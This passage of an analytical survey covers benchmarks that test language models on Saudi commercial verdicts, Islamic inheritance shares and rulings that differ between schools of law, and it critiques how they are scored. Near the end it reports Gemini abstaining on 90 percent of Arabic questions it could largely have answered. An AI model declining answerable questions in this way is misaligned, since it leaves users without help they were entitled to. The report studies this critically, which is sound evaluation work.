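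Adding a step before the search solved much of the problem. Gemini 3.6 Flash read the facts, listed up to five points in dispute, and wrote a sentence in the style of a statute, some keywords and a guess at the right chapter for each point. Searching with these instead of the full facts raised the Evidence score from 0.207, the best result without this step, to 0.696. The Family Law score hardly changed, at 0.864.

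This fits the idea that identifying the issue is a separate skill from knowing the rule. A lawyer does the same when turning "he says he never divorced her" into a question about the burden of proof. But the cases are invented and all of one type, so it is unclear how well the method would work on real commercial files like those where *ALARB*'s search failed. Shibli and colleagues also didn't test whether a model answers correctly once it has the right articles.

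### From facts to a verdict

The most demanding test is *ALARB*, in which a model must decide a whole case. It contains 13,344 judgments by Saudi commercial courts. A language model divided each judgment into numbered facts, steps of reasoning and a verdict. The plaintiff won in 62 percent of the cases and the defendant in 5 percent, and the court dismissed the rest, often because it had no jurisdiction.

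The models predicted the verdict in 1,329 cases under three conditions: with only the facts; with the facts and the articles the court cited; or with the facts and the court's reasoning. GPT-4o compared each prediction with the real verdict and marked it correct, partially correct or incorrect. A wrong sum of money counted as incorrect, while "partially correct" was mostly for small differences in style and expression.

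The table gives the percentages of correct and incorrect verdicts. The remainder were mostly partially correct.

| Model | Facts: correct | Facts: incorrect | With articles: correct | With articles: incorrect | With reasoning: correct | With reasoning: incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.7 | 29.9 | 46.0 | 25.0 | 65.7 | 2.7 |
| o4-mini | 22.9 | 30.9 | 27.6 | 28.5 | 61.3 | 2.0 |
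| Qwen3-14B | 31.5 | 31.9 | 44.6 | 26.7 | 64.5 | 4.1 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 32.9 | 33.9 | 36.3 | 31.5 | 70.6 | 2.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.8 | 32.4 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 51.0 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B, fine-tuned | 37.3 | 24.1 | 45.3 | 19.0 | 65.9 | 3.1 |

These models are from 2024 and 2025, and GPT-4o may have had an advantage as both contestant and judge.

The "correct" columns make the models look worse than they were. When given the court's reasoning, ten of the 12 models tested were incorrect less than 6 percent of the time. Most of their verdicts that weren't marked correct were partially correct, and may have differed from the court's only in wording. *ALARB* treats the modest scores in this condition as a sign of how hard legal Arabic is to interpret, but the percentage of incorrect verdicts is a better guide to whether a model understood the case.

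By that measure, providing the cited articles helped little. GPT-4o was incorrect in 29.9 percent of cases without them and 25.0 percent with them, and a few smaller models did worse with them. On the Emirati questions, by contrast, including the statute in the prompt was enough for almost full marks.

The choice of statutes probably explains much of the difference. About 94 percent of the citations in the dataset are to the laws on commercial courts, evidence and civil procedure. These laws help a court decide whether it can hear a case and what counts as proof, but they are less useful for deciding what a buyer owes a supplier. Saudi Arabia had no general civil code until 2023, and judges decided contract disputes largely by uncodified fiqh. The new code isn't among the eight sources in the dataset. A model given all the cited articles could still lack the rule that decided the case, so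 its errors aren't necessarily errors of reasoning.

Another task gave the models the facts, the articles and the court's reasoning with up to six final steps removed, and asked them to complete the argument and reach a verdict. Every model made more errors as more steps were removed, which suggests that the final steps nearly state the result. If so, the scores with the full reasoning measure reading comprehension more than legal judgment.

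The researchers fine-tuned the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on 12,012 examples from the other cases. When given only the facts, the model then reached the correct verdict 37.3 percent of the time, up from 15.8 percent and close to GPT-4o's 38.7 percent. It did better than GPT-4o when three or more steps of the court's reasoning were missing.

Some of this improvement was in style. With only the facts in the prompt, correct verdicts rose by 21.5 points, but incorrect ones fell by 8.3. The other 13.2 points came from verdicts that would previously have been partially correct, so the model may mainly have learned to write like a Saudi court. With the court's reasoning in the prompt, incorrect verdicts didn't fall at all. The best evidence that the model learned something about deciding cases is that, when it was given the articles, its incorrect verdicts fell from 29.6 to 19.0 percent, well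 below GPT-4o's 25.0.

Two models also reasoned in English about 100 of the cases, with the articles supplied. Gemma's correct verdicts rose from 29.6 to 39 percent, and GPT-4o's were almost unchanged at 45 percent. As in the translation experiment on Taiwan's exams, there was no clear sign that English made the models use common-law reasoning. But the baseline scores cover all 1,329 cases rather than the same 100, and chance alone could produce much of Gemma's gain.

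### Countries and fields without a test

*Evaluating Arabic Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of Arabic benchmarks, covers legal tests for only Saudi Arabia and Morocco. A set of Emirati legal questions has since been added to these. *Parameter Efficient Fine Tuning Llama 3.1 for Answering Arabic Legal Questions* includes a little material on Jordan, but it is mainly a study of how to train one model rather than a benchmark.

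No benchmark on Egyptian law appears to exist as of early December 2026. This is the most serious gap, given Egypt's size and its influence on other Arab codes. Algeria, Iraq, Lebanon, Tunisia and most other Arab League members also seem to have no established tests, though small, little-known datasets may exist.

Even in the countries that have tests, the tests cover only some areas of law. The Saudi judgments are all commercial, the Saudi family cases are all about confirming a divorce, and the Moroccan questions are mostly about crime and procedure. None of the Saudi, Moroccan or Emirati tests reports a separate score for labour law or tenancy. No test seems to cover family law for non-Muslims, which matters in Egypt and Lebanon.

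None of these benchmarks tests a model on the same facts under the laws of two Arab states, as CrossLex does for China, California and Germany. Family law would be a practical place to start, since Saudi Arabia and Morocco both have recent codes. Lawyers from each country could remove the details that identify the country from Shibli and colleagues' 200 divorce stories and record each story's outcome under their own law. Testing a model on the stories whose outcomes differ would show whether it confuses the two codes.

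## Calculating shares under Islamic inheritance law

Researchers have tested models on the classical rules of inheritance far more than on other parts of Muslim family law. The rules give most relatives a fixed fraction of the estate, so a case usually has one right answer within a school of law, and a program can check it. Few other legal questions can be settled by a step-by-step procedure, but *Theoretical Foundations of Computational Islamic Jurisprudence (Fiqh)* (2026) describes an inheritance case as a finite set of linear equations and inequalities that such a procedure can always solve.

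### From the family to the fractions

An estate first pays the dead person's debts and any bequests, which can't exceed a third of it unless the heirs agree. The rest goes to the relatives in four steps:

1. List the surviving relatives. Full siblings, siblings through the father and siblings through the mother count as different kinds of heir.
2. Exclude anyone whom a nearer relative blocks. A son blocks grandsons and brothers, and a father blocks uncles.
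3. Assign the fixed shares. A wife gets 1/8 if her husband left children and 1/4 if he didn't. Two or more daughters share 2/3 if there is no son. Residuary heirs, mostly male relatives through the male line, take whatever is left.
4. Add up the shares, and correct them if they come to more or less than the whole estate.

In a typical case, a man leaves a wife, two daughters, a full brother and 12,000 dirhams. The wife gets 1,500 and the daughters get 8,000 between them. The brother, as residuary heir, takes the remaining 2,500, so the shares need no correction.

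The steps interact, so a relative who inherits nothing can still reduce another heir's share. Suppose someone leaves a mother, a father and four maternal half-sisters. The father blocks the half-sisters from inheriting. But in the majority Sunni view, they still reduce the mother's share from 1/3 to 1/6, and the father takes the other 5/6. A model that drops excluded relatives from the rest of the calculation will give the mother twice her correct share.

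### When the shares don't add up

Fixed shares can exceed the estate. A woman leaves a husband, who is due 1/2 because she had no children, and two full sisters, who are due 2/3 between them. Together that makes 3/6 + 4/6 = 7/6. Sunni law scales everyone down in proportion (*'awl*):

reduced share = original share / sum of all the shares

The husband's share becomes 1/2 ÷ 7/6 = 3/7, and the two sisters' combined share becomes 4/7. From an estate of 84,000, he receives 36,000 and each sister receives 24,000.

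The opposite problem arises when the shares leave a surplus and no residuary heir can take it. A mother is due 1/6 and an only daughter 1/2, so from an estate of 84,000 they first receive 14,000 and 42,000, which leaves 28,000. This surplus goes back to them in proportion to their shares (*radd*). The mother gets another 7,000 and the daughter another 21,000, for totals of 21,000 and 63,000. A husband or wife normally gets none of the surplus. If a man leaves only a wife (1/4) and a full sister (1/2), the wife stays at 1/4 and the sister's share rises to 3/4.

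Even these sums depend on the school of law. Twelver Shi'i law, which Iran applies, rejects the proportional reduction. In the first case, the husband keeps his full half, 42,000, and the sisters bear the whole shortfall, receiving 21,000 each. A Sunni family and a Shi'i family could therefore ask a model the same question and need answers that differ by 6,000 for the husband.

### A thousand multiple-choice questions

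Bouchekif and colleagues, mostly at Hamad Bin Khalifa University in Qatar, built the main inheritance tests. In *Assessing Large Language Models on Islamic Legal Reasoning* (2025), they gave seven models 1,000 questions in Arabic, each with six options. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the questions from fatwas on the website IslamWeb, and four experts in Islamic studies reviewed them. Half the questions are at beginner level and ask who inherits and what the basic shares are. The other half are advanced and involve more heirs, several generations or exact sums.

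The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Fanar and ALLaM are Arabic models from Qatar and Saudi Arabia, and all seven models are from 2025 or earlier.

| Model | Beginner | Advanced | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 94.4 | 92.4 | 93.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| GPT-4.5 | 86.8 | 61.2 | 74.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 57.8 | 39.8 | 48.8 |
| Fanar | 60.4 | 35.8 | 48.1 |
| Mistral Saba | 58.6 | 30.4 | 44.5 |
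| ALLaM 7B | 58.0 | 27.8 | 42.9 |

GPT-4.5 scored fairly close to the leaders on beginner questions but dropped 26 points on advanced ones, while o3 dropped only two. Both are OpenAI models, but only o3 reasons at length before answering. This suggests that GPT-4.5 had learned most of the basic rules but made mistakes when it had to apply several in sequence. Training for Arabic didn't make up for ALLaM's small size, and its score on advanced questions was not far above the 17 percent expected from guessing.

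To find out where the weaker models went wrong, experts read their explanations for 142 questions that all of these models had failed. The table shows, for three models, the percentage of errors that arose at each step.

| Step | ALLaM | Fanar | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the case | 4.2 | 4.9 | 0.7 |
| Applying the rules on heirs, blocking and shares | 38.0 | 47.9 | 44.4 |
| Simple arithmetic | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
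| Correcting the total or the common denominator | 54.2 | 43.7 | 50.7 |

In a reading error, Fanar gave the mother's share when the question was about the brothers' share. In a rule error, it gave a mother nothing because the deceased had a son, although she is due 1/6. In an arithmetic error, ALLaM calculated one-eighth of 24,000 as 6,000. These 142 questions are the ones that every weak model got wrong, so the last step probably matters more here than in ordinary cases.

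The last row also mixes errors that cost an heir money with errors that don't. Jurists traditionally avoid fractions by dividing the estate into enough equal parts that every heir gets a whole number of them. In one question, a man leaves a wife, four daughters, three full brothers and five full sisters, along with some nephews whom the brothers block. With 24 parts, the wife gets three, the daughters 16 and the siblings five. A brother gets twice as much as a sister, so the siblings' portion must be divisible by 11 (3 × 2 + 5). Multiplying everything by 11 gives 264 parts, of which the wife gets 33. Gemini's response included a note that the total needed correcting, but its final answer was the uncorrected three. That answer is wrong, but the widow would have received the same amount, because 3/24 and 33/264 both equal one-eighth.

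Gemini's failure to redistribute a surplus was more serious. In a case with a wife and a full sister, it gave them 1/4 and 1/2 and left the remaining quarter of the estate unassigned.

Some correct answers also came with faulty explanations. The experts read the explanations for 40 correct answers and found basic mistakes in 27.5 percent of ALLaM's, 32.5 percent of Fanar's and 47 percent of Llama's, while Gemini's were sound. Fanar, for instance, gave a mother the right share because it assumed the dead man had children, though the question mentioned none.

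### The 2025 competition

These 1,000 questions came from a shared task, a competition in which organisers publish data and outside teams submit systems. The overview, *QIAS 2025* (Bouchekif, Rashwani and colleagues, 2025), describes 22,000 inheritance questions. About half come from the IslamWeb fatwas and half from cases solved by Almwareeth, an online inheritance calculator. Teams had 20,000 questions for training, 1,000 for development and 1,000 for the final test, with equal numbers of beginner and advanced questions. An earlier release also had an intermediate level, so scores by level don't always match between papers. A separate track tested general Islamic knowledge.

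The winning team fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, and scored 97.2 percent. The organisers' baseline, Fanar without training for the task, scored 51.5 percent. A small model can evidently learn this procedure from enough examples, at least when the test cases resemble the training cases.

AlDahoul and Zaki (2025), in *Benchmarking the Legal Reasoning of LLMs in Arabic Islamic Inheritance Cases*, tested o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the final questions without further training, and each scored between 87.9 and 88.4 percent. Taking the majority answer raised the score to 92.7 percent. If the models' errors had been independent, a vote would have reached about 96 percent, so their errors overlapped more than chance would predict, but not completely.

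Fine-tuning raised GPT-4o's score on the development questions from 70.1 to 86.6 percent but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 91.5 to 74.6 percent. AlDahoul and Zaki suspect that the training data caused the drop because it gave only the letter of the right option. A model that normally reasons before answering may have learned to skip the reasoning.

Small choices in how a test is run can affect scores as much as the choice of model. In *CVPD at QIAS 2025 Shared Task* (Bekhouche, Sellam and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 87.6 percent when given one question at a time and 68.7 percent when given 50 in one prompt, so the second score alone would badly understate its ability.

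### From choosing an option to dividing an estate

The question about the estate of 12,000 dirhams, a sample from the 2025 competition, shows a weakness of the multiple-choice format. Each option lists amounts for the wife, the daughters and the brother. A model that knows only that the wife gets 1/8 can rule out the three options that don't give her 1,500. It can also rule out one of the other three, because the amounts add up to 12,500, which is more than the estate. The model can therefore narrow six options to two without working out what the daughters are due or why the brother inherits.

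For 2026 the organisers dropped the answer options. A system must now read a case and list the heirs, the blocked relatives, the initial shares, any correction and the final division. The data comes from *MAWARITH* (Bouchekif, Gaben and colleagues, 2026), which has 12,000 training cases and 500 test cases in Arabic. Almwareeth solved each case, and experts added explanations. All the answers follow the majority Sunni opinion, so the Twelver answer to the case of the husband and two sisters would be marked wrong.

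The score, called MIR-E, is a weighted sum of four parts:

MIR-E = 0.30 × heirs + 0.30 × shares + 0.10 × correction + 0.30 × final division

- The heirs part is the F1 score for the list of people who inherit, multiplied by the fraction of those heirs whose number is right (two sisters, say, and not three).
- The shares part is the fraction of heirs whose initial share is right.
- The correction part is 1 if the system chooses correctly between a reduction, a return and neither. By the published definition it counts only if the first two parts are perfect.
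- The final part is the fraction of heirs whose final share is right.

If a model lists the husband and the two sisters, gives them 1/2 and 2/3, and recognises that the shares need reducing, but gets the division wrong, it scores 0.30 + 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.70, even though no heir would receive the right amount.

Partial credit helps to locate errors, but it produces a headline score that overstates how often a model gets a whole case right. AL-Smadi (2026), in *QU-NLP at QIAS 2026*, reports a score of 90.0 percent for a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B that got every step right in only 65.5 percent of cases. The second figure matters more to a family that wants to divide an estate.

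The proportion of completely correct cases fell as follows:

| Steps completed without error | Cases (%) |
|---|---|
| Heirs | 84.0 |
| Heirs and shares | 81.2 |
| Heirs, shares and correction | 79.4 |
| All four | 65.5 |

The large final drop only partly supports AL-Smadi's conclusion that arithmetic is the main bottleneck. The drop covers about 70 cases, but AL-Smadi counts only 29 calculation errors. Some of the others may be wrong shares that went undetected earlier, because the scoring rule for shares accepts any value within 0.1 of the correct one on a scale from 0 to 1. A model can therefore give a wife 1/6 instead of 1/8 without losing marks. In one of AL-Smadi's worked examples, the model got two of three shares wrong and still earned two-thirds of the marks for shares. The tolerance for the final division is much tighter, so such an error would be detected only there and would look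 like bad arithmetic.

The heirs part of the score can be too strict. In another example, the model correctly excluded the father's half-uncle but lost a third of the marks for that part because it used a shortened name for him.

The mix of cases also limits what the score can show. Of the 500 test cases, 456 need no correction, 39 need a reduction and only five need a surplus returned. A system that handled heirs and shares perfectly but applied neither correction would lose at most 0.4 points on each of those 44 cases and score about 96.5 percent, enough to have won the competition.

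### Results in 2026

*QIAS 2026* (Bouchekif, Eltanbouly and colleagues, 2026) lists eight teams' results, given here as percentages.

| Team | Method | MIR-E |
|---|---|---|
| CVPD | A 9-billion-parameter model that sees similar solved cases | 93.5 |
| Simplicity | A model reads the case and a program calculates | 93.1 |
| KMS | Prompting alone | 91.6 |
| QU-NLP | Fine-tuned Qwen3-4B | 90.7 |
| PSL | Prompting alone | 89.8 |
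| AGS-KSU | Prompting alone, with GPT-5.4 Thinking | 84 |
| Silah | Fine-tuned Fanar | 82.6 |
| UTLM | Prompting alone | 74.2 |

The gap between the first two teams is worth two cases out of 500, so it says nothing about which method is better.

GPT-5.4 Thinking is the newest model here, and OpenAI has released several stronger ones since. Its score is also hard to trust, because Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and cheaper model, scored 90.1 percent on the same *MAWARITH* test cases using only a prompt. GPT-5.4 seems unlikely to be worse at fractions or Islamic law. Differences in the prompts or trouble with the required output format are more plausible explanations.

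Format matters for smaller models. In *CVPD at QIAS 2026*, Swaileh, Zighem and colleagues (2026) tested five such models on the 200 development cases before building their system. Gemma 3 12B scored 1 percent because it produced no usable answer for 193 cases.

In *MAWARITH*, five models with downloadable weights scored between 32.8 and 43.7 percent, and Bouchekif and colleagues see a wide gap between commercial and open models. Some of the gap may come from the test's limit of 4,096 tokens per case, which could cut off a model that reasons at length, such as Qwen3-32B. But many of the errors were clearly mistakes of law. Llama sometimes let brothers and uncles inherit alongside a son, who blocks them. Across the five models whose heir errors the paper counts, the models wrongly included a relative about twice as often as they wrongly excluded one.

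Most of Gemini's errors also came early. It got the first part fully right in 390 of the 500 cases. In 373 of those it also got the shares right, and in 372 of those it chose the right correction. So a strong model that has the right heirs and shares has almost none of the trouble with corrections that stood out in the multiple-choice study, although few cases in the newer test need a reduction or a return. Systems still write out the traditional whole-number parts, which caused many of the earlier errors, but they now lose marks for them only if an heir's final share is wrong.

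### Letting a program calculate

Once someone has entered the relatives, an ordinary program can block heirs, assign shares and correct them without error. Such calculators predate chatbots, and one produced the reference answers for these tests. But they can't identify the relatives from a family's own description. In Arabic, the same word for "brother" can refer to a full brother or to a half-brother on either side, and whether he inherits can depend on which he is.

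In the Simplicity team's system, as Bouchekif and colleagues describe it, a commercial language model only identifies the relatives in the text. The system then converts them into standard categories of heir, and a program applies the rules and calculates the shares.

Since the reference answers also came from a calculator, a sound program given the right relatives should reproduce nearly all of them. Most of the 6.9 points that Simplicity lost must therefore come from misread relatives, names that didn't match the expected labels, or rules on which the two programs differ. Misread relatives would worry a user most. The test cases are also easier to read than everyday descriptions of a family, because each just lists the relatives and their numbers ("A person died leaving..."). A real user might mention a stepson or an estranged wife, or leave out a half-brother the family doesn't speak to.

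CVPD also relied on a program, but at an earlier stage. A calculator solved about 100,000 invented cases, and for each test question the system retrieved the most similar ones and showed them to Qwen3.5-9B, which wrote the answer itself. Without this help, the same model scored 34.7 percent on the development cases. That score isn't strictly comparable with CVPD's test score because the development cases were a different mix, with a surplus to return in more than a third of them, but the improvement is far too large to come from the mix alone. With so many solved cases available, though, the model may often have needed only to adapt an almost identical one. Swaileh and colleagues attributed 42 percent of the remaining errors to blocking and 31 percent to fractions, both of which a program at the end would have handled.

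The scores alone give only modest support for taking the calculation away from the model. Simplicity beat the best prompt-only system by 1.5 points, but the teams used different models and prompts. A fair comparison would run one model twice on the same cases, once asking for the whole division and once asking only for the relatives.

The better argument for a program is that people can check it. It gives the same answer every time, a jurist can read its rules, and a user can choose which school's rules it applies. The assistant described in *Fanar-Sadiq* (2026) has an inheritance calculator with explicit settings for the schools, but the calculator only helps if the assistant sends the question to it. Fanar-Sadiq scored only 36.8 percent in *MAWARITH*, which describes it as looking up rules in inheritance books and fatwas, so the test questions may not have reached the calculator.

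### What carries over to other questions

A high score on these tests is good evidence that a model can follow a long chain of conditional rules in Arabic, which many models in 2025 couldn't do. Finding and interpreting a religious text is a different skill. One team in the 2025 competition gave Fanar retrieved passages on both tracks. According to the *QIAS 2025* overview, Fanar's score rose from 55 to 80 percent on general Islamic knowledge, but only from 44 to 45 percent on inheritance. The passages helped with what Fanar didn't know but not with carrying out a procedure. Conversely, a model that divides estates perfectly might still answer questions about fasting poorly.

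Inheritance is easy to test because the shares can be calculated, but most family disputes can't be settled by calculation. In a custody case, a judge has to weigh evidence about a child's welfare, and two careful judges can disagree. A model's accuracy in calculating shares doesn't show how it would handle such a case.

Some questions about inheritance are just as open. Asked whether a mother may favour one of her children, the models gave the majority view that nobody may change the shares. The experts wanted them to add that Ahmad ibn Hanbal, the founder of the Hanbali school, allowed a parent, while alive, to give more to a child who is poor or ill. A worried parent would probably want to know this, and calculating the shares would not reveal it.

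*MAWARITH* leaves out the hardest family situations, such as an unborn heir, a missing person or several deaths in succession, which the organisers plan to add. It also tests classical law, which a court may not apply unchanged. For example, if an Egyptian dies leaving a son and the daughter of another son who died earlier, the living son blocks his niece under the classical rules and takes everything. Egypt's 1946 law on bequests gives her the share her father would have had, up to a third of the estate, unless her grandparent had already provided for her. A model could therefore score 100 percent on *MAWARITH* and still get her share wrong under Egyptian law.

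## Rulings that differ between schools of Islamic law

The inheritance tests avoid disputes between schools by following the majority Sunni opinion. This doesn't work for many questions about worship and marriage, because the four Sunni schools can split evenly.

*Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly et al., 2025) gives the example of a funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere. The Prophet once led such a prayer for the Najashi, the ruler of Abyssinia. The Hanafi and Maliki schools treat this as a privilege of the Prophet alone, so they don't prescribe the prayer. The Shafi'i and Hanbali schools do prescribe it. They rely on two authentic reports and argue that anyone who calls the prayer a privilege of the Prophet needs evidence.

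Suppose a woman in London asks whether she may join a funeral prayer at her local mosque for her father, who has just been buried in Karachi. The correct answer is yes or no depending on her school, so a benchmark with a single reference answer would mark two schools' rulings wrong.

Tests of language models handle disagreement between schools in different ways. FiqhQA (Atif and colleagues) names a school in every question. *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering* (Bhatia, Mubarak and colleagues, 2026) keeps only questions with one short, undisputed answer. *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) includes some questions that offer one ruling from each school, and records which one the model picks.

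### One question, four reference answers

FiqhQA takes its rulings from the Kuwaiti Fiqh Encyclopedia, which sets out the schools' positions topic by topic. Its 120 questions cover prayer, fasting, purification, almsgiving, pilgrimage, and marriage and divorce. Each question has a reference answer for each of the four schools, in Arabic and in English, for a total of 960 question-answer pairs.

GPT-4o turned the rulings into questions and answers and translated them into English, and people checked both steps. GPT-4o also graded the models' answers, giving 3 points if an answer had the same meaning as the reference, 2 if it partly agreed with the reference, and 1 if it contradicted it. The table gives the percentage of answers at each score for the six models tested, all from 2024 or early 2025.

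| Model | English: full | English: partial | English: wrong | Arabic: full | Arabic: partial | Arabic: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46 | 38 | 17 | 28 | 53 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41 | 44 | 16 | 26 | 51 | 23 |
| Fanar 9B | 37 | 38 | 26 | 28 | 48 | 24 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 24 | 39 | 38 | 6 | 36 | 58 |
| ALLaM 7B | 24 | 36 | 40 | 9 | 45 | 46 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 15 | 46 | 39 | 7 | 47 | 47 |

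GPT-4o came first on a test that it had helped to write, translate and grade. Abdelaal and colleagues worry about this circularity, and GPT-4o's five-point lead over Gemini in English is too small to rule out an unfair advantage.

Full credit can also require more than the right ruling. The Maliki reference answer on the absent funeral includes the argument about the Najashi. If a model replied only that Malikis don't prescribe the prayer, its ruling would be right, but a judge looking for identical meaning might give it 2 points. Atif and colleagues acknowledge that an answer can also lose a point for including extra relevant information. GPT-4o therefore probably gave the right ruling in English more than 46 percent of the time, and at most about 84 percent.

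A correct ruling doesn't show that a model can tell the schools apart. A model that gave the same answer for every school could be right for all four where they agree, and if it answered "not prescribed" to the funeral question, it would be right for two of the four. FiqhQA's entries record whether the schools agree, so its results could be reported separately for questions where they agree and questions where they differ. Giving credit only when a model gets all four schools right, as CrossLex does with China, California and Germany, would be more informative still.

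### Do models know Hanafi law best?

The next table shows the percentage of fully correct answers by school for the three strongest models.

| Model and language | Hanafi | Hanbali | Shafi'i | Maliki |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, English | 56 | 49 | 41 | 37 |
| GPT-4o, Arabic | 30 | 28 | 29 | 26 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, English | 50 | 42 | 36 | 34 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Arabic | 31 | 26 | 28 | 17 |
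| Fanar 9B, English | 35 | 35 | 42 | 35 |
| Fanar 9B, Arabic | 31 | 29 | 28 | 23 |

In English, GPT-4o was fully correct on 56 percent of Hanafi questions and 37 percent of Maliki ones. With 120 questions per school, a 19-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Atif and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's training data contained more Hanafi material, since the web seems to have more of it, for instance on the question-and-answer site IslamQA.org. Gemini has a gap of 16 points in their figures, although they write that it doesn't show the same disparity.

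The explanation is a conjecture, because Atif and colleagues didn't measure how much text each school has online and OpenAI doesn't publish its training data. GPT-4o's Hanafi advantage almost disappears in Arabic, which would make sense if the extra Hanafi material is mostly in English. The advantage may also come from better Hanafi reference answers, since the researchers know that school best and corrected several entries where they noticed mistakes. But that can't fully explain it, because Fanar answered the same English questions and did no better on Hanafi law than on Maliki law.

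GPT-4o's scores on IslamicMMLU, an independent benchmark, suggest that it has no general strength in Hanafi law. On the Arabic multiple-choice questions, it scored 75.9 percent on Hanafi law, 76.9 on Maliki, 78.3 on Shafi'i and 83.7 on Hanbali. The FiqhQA result is therefore better described as an advantage on that benchmark's questions in English. To test the training-data explanation properly, researchers could use a model whose training data is public, count how much of the text belongs to each school, and check whether the model is more accurate on schools with more text.

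### The drop in Arabic

Every model got fewer fully correct answers in Arabic than in English, which surprised Atif and colleagues because the source and the original questions were in Arabic. In the published version of their paper, they add a significance test across the six models (p = 0.0005). They also withdraw the preprint's explanation that the predominance of English in training data was the likely cause, and call for more research before drawing a conclusion.

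The drop in Arabic is consistent across all six models, but the test can't identify its cause. GPT-4o graded all the answers, so if it was stricter in Arabic, every model's score would have fallen.

When GPT-4o was the model being tested, its fully correct answers fell from 46 to 28 percent, while partially correct answers rose by 15 points and wrong ones rose only from 17 to 19 percent. It therefore contradicted the reference answer about as often in both languages, and most of the drop came from answers getting partial instead of full credit. Fanar's share of wrong answers fell slightly. One would expect these changes if grading accounted for part of the drop.

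Legal vocabulary could be one cause. Most schools use the Arabic words *fard* and *wajib* interchangeably for an obligatory act, but Hanafi jurists reserve *wajib* for a weaker grade of obligation. Atif and colleagues say their grading prompt didn't account for such differences. If a Shafi'i reference answer has *wajib* and the model writes *fard*, they mean the same thing, but a judge comparing the Arabic texts might see a discrepancy. In English, both words may become "obligatory", which avoids that problem but can also hide a real error if a model confuses the two grades in a Hanafi answer. The Arabic scores may therefore be too low and the English scores too high.

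GPT-4o's results by school fit this idea but don't prove it. The share of Hanafi questions it answered wrongly rose from 10 percent in English to 22 percent in Arabic, while the share for Shafi'i questions fell from 18 to 12 percent.

GPT-4o's real loss in Arabic could be anywhere from two or three points, if grading accounts for the whole shift to partial credit, to 18 points, if it accounts for none of it. The published figures can't narrow this range. Human graders checked a sample in both languages and agreed with the judge less in Arabic, but an agreement coefficient doesn't show whether the judge was too harsh or too lenient. Comparing the average human mark with the average GPT-4o mark in each language would show that.

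Grading is a much weaker explanation for Gemma's results, because its wrong answers rose from 38 to 58 percent. A judge that is strict about wording might give an answer 2 points instead of 3, but it would have to misread the answer badly to mark it as contradicting the reference.

Bhatia and colleagues' benchmark, IslamicFaithQA, is a useful check because its short answers leave less room for partial credit. Its 3,810 questions, in Arabic and English, cover subjects from inheritance to the life of the Prophet, and a model judge marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Eleven of the 15 models did better in English than in Arabic. Llama 3.1 8B scored 25.8 percent in English and 13.0 percent in Arabic, a proportional drop at least as large as GPT-4o's on FiqhQA.

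But ALLaM 7B, built for Arabic, scored 42.7 percent in Arabic and 32.8 percent in English. On FiqhQA, by contrast, 24 percent of its answers were fully correct in English and 9 percent in Arabic. The larger Fanar-2 scored about 48 percent in both languages. The two benchmarks cover different subjects, and Bhatia and colleagues caution that models used as judges can be inconsistent across languages. Still, the results suggest that small general-purpose models are weaker in Arabic on Islamic questions, and that the gap between languages for Arabic-centred models depends a good deal on the test.

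### When a model should decline to answer

If a model declines to answer, the user can still ask a scholar, but they may act on a wrong answer. Atif and colleagues quote a proverb among jurists that whoever says "I don't know" has amassed half of knowledge. They tested whether models would admit to not knowing on a tenth of FiqhQA's questions, 12 for each school in each language.

The basic prompt warned that mistakes could do great harm and told the model to reply "I don't know" if it had the slightest doubt, threatening it with jail if it didn't. The strict prompt added that the user would be imprisoned and fined for the model's mistakes.

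With the strict prompt in Arabic, Gemini 2.0 Flash abstained on 90 percent of questions, Fanar on 84 percent and GPT-4o on 38 percent. GPT-4o was wrong on 30 percent, which leaves about 32 percent right. These figures aren't comparable with the 19 percent of wrong Arabic answers in the main test, because the abstention test seems to count many partially correct answers as wrong. With the basic English prompt, GPT-4o answered every question and got about 45 percent wrong, compared with 17 percent in the main test.

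Gemini abstained on 90 percent of questions in Arabic, which Atif and colleagues describe as conservative and reliable behaviour. It was certainly conservative, but Gemini must have withheld many useful answers, because its Arabic answers in the main test were at least partly right 77 percent of the time.

Gemini's abstentions also depended heavily on language. With the basic prompt, it abstained on 90 percent of questions in Arabic and 20 percent in English, although its rates of wrong answers in the main test were much closer, at 23 and 16 percent. Fanar unexpectedly abstained less when warned. In English, its abstention rate fell from 25 percent with the basic prompt to 4 percent with the strict one. With the strict prompt, 54 percent of its answers were wrong. Much of this looks like a reaction to the prompt's wording, with little connection to what the models knew.

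To find out whether a model can detect which questions it is likely to get wrong, researchers would have to compare its abstentions with its answers to the same questions under an ordinary prompt. If it mainly declines questions it would otherwise get wrong, it can do this to some extent, but if it declines right and wrong ones equally, it is only answering less. Atif and colleagues have the data for this comparison but report only the overall rates.

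### How the penalty changes the ranking

Whether GPT-4o or Gemini did better depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer. A simple score gives one point for a right answer, nothing for an abstention, and a penalty for a wrong answer:

score = percentage right − penalty × percentage wrong

For GPT-4o with the strict Arabic prompt, this is 32 − 30 × penalty. Suppose Gemini's remaining 10 percent split into 9 percent right and 1 percent wrong, as with the basic prompt.

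| Penalty for a wrong answer | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Always "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 17 | 8.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | −28 | 7 | 0 |

GPT-4o leads until the penalty reaches about 0.8 (32 − 30 × 0.8 = 8, against 9 − 0.8 = 8.2 for Gemini). With a penalty above about 1.07, GPT-4o scores lower than a program that declines every question. A benchmark that reports only accuracy in effect sets the penalty at zero, so it favours models that guess.

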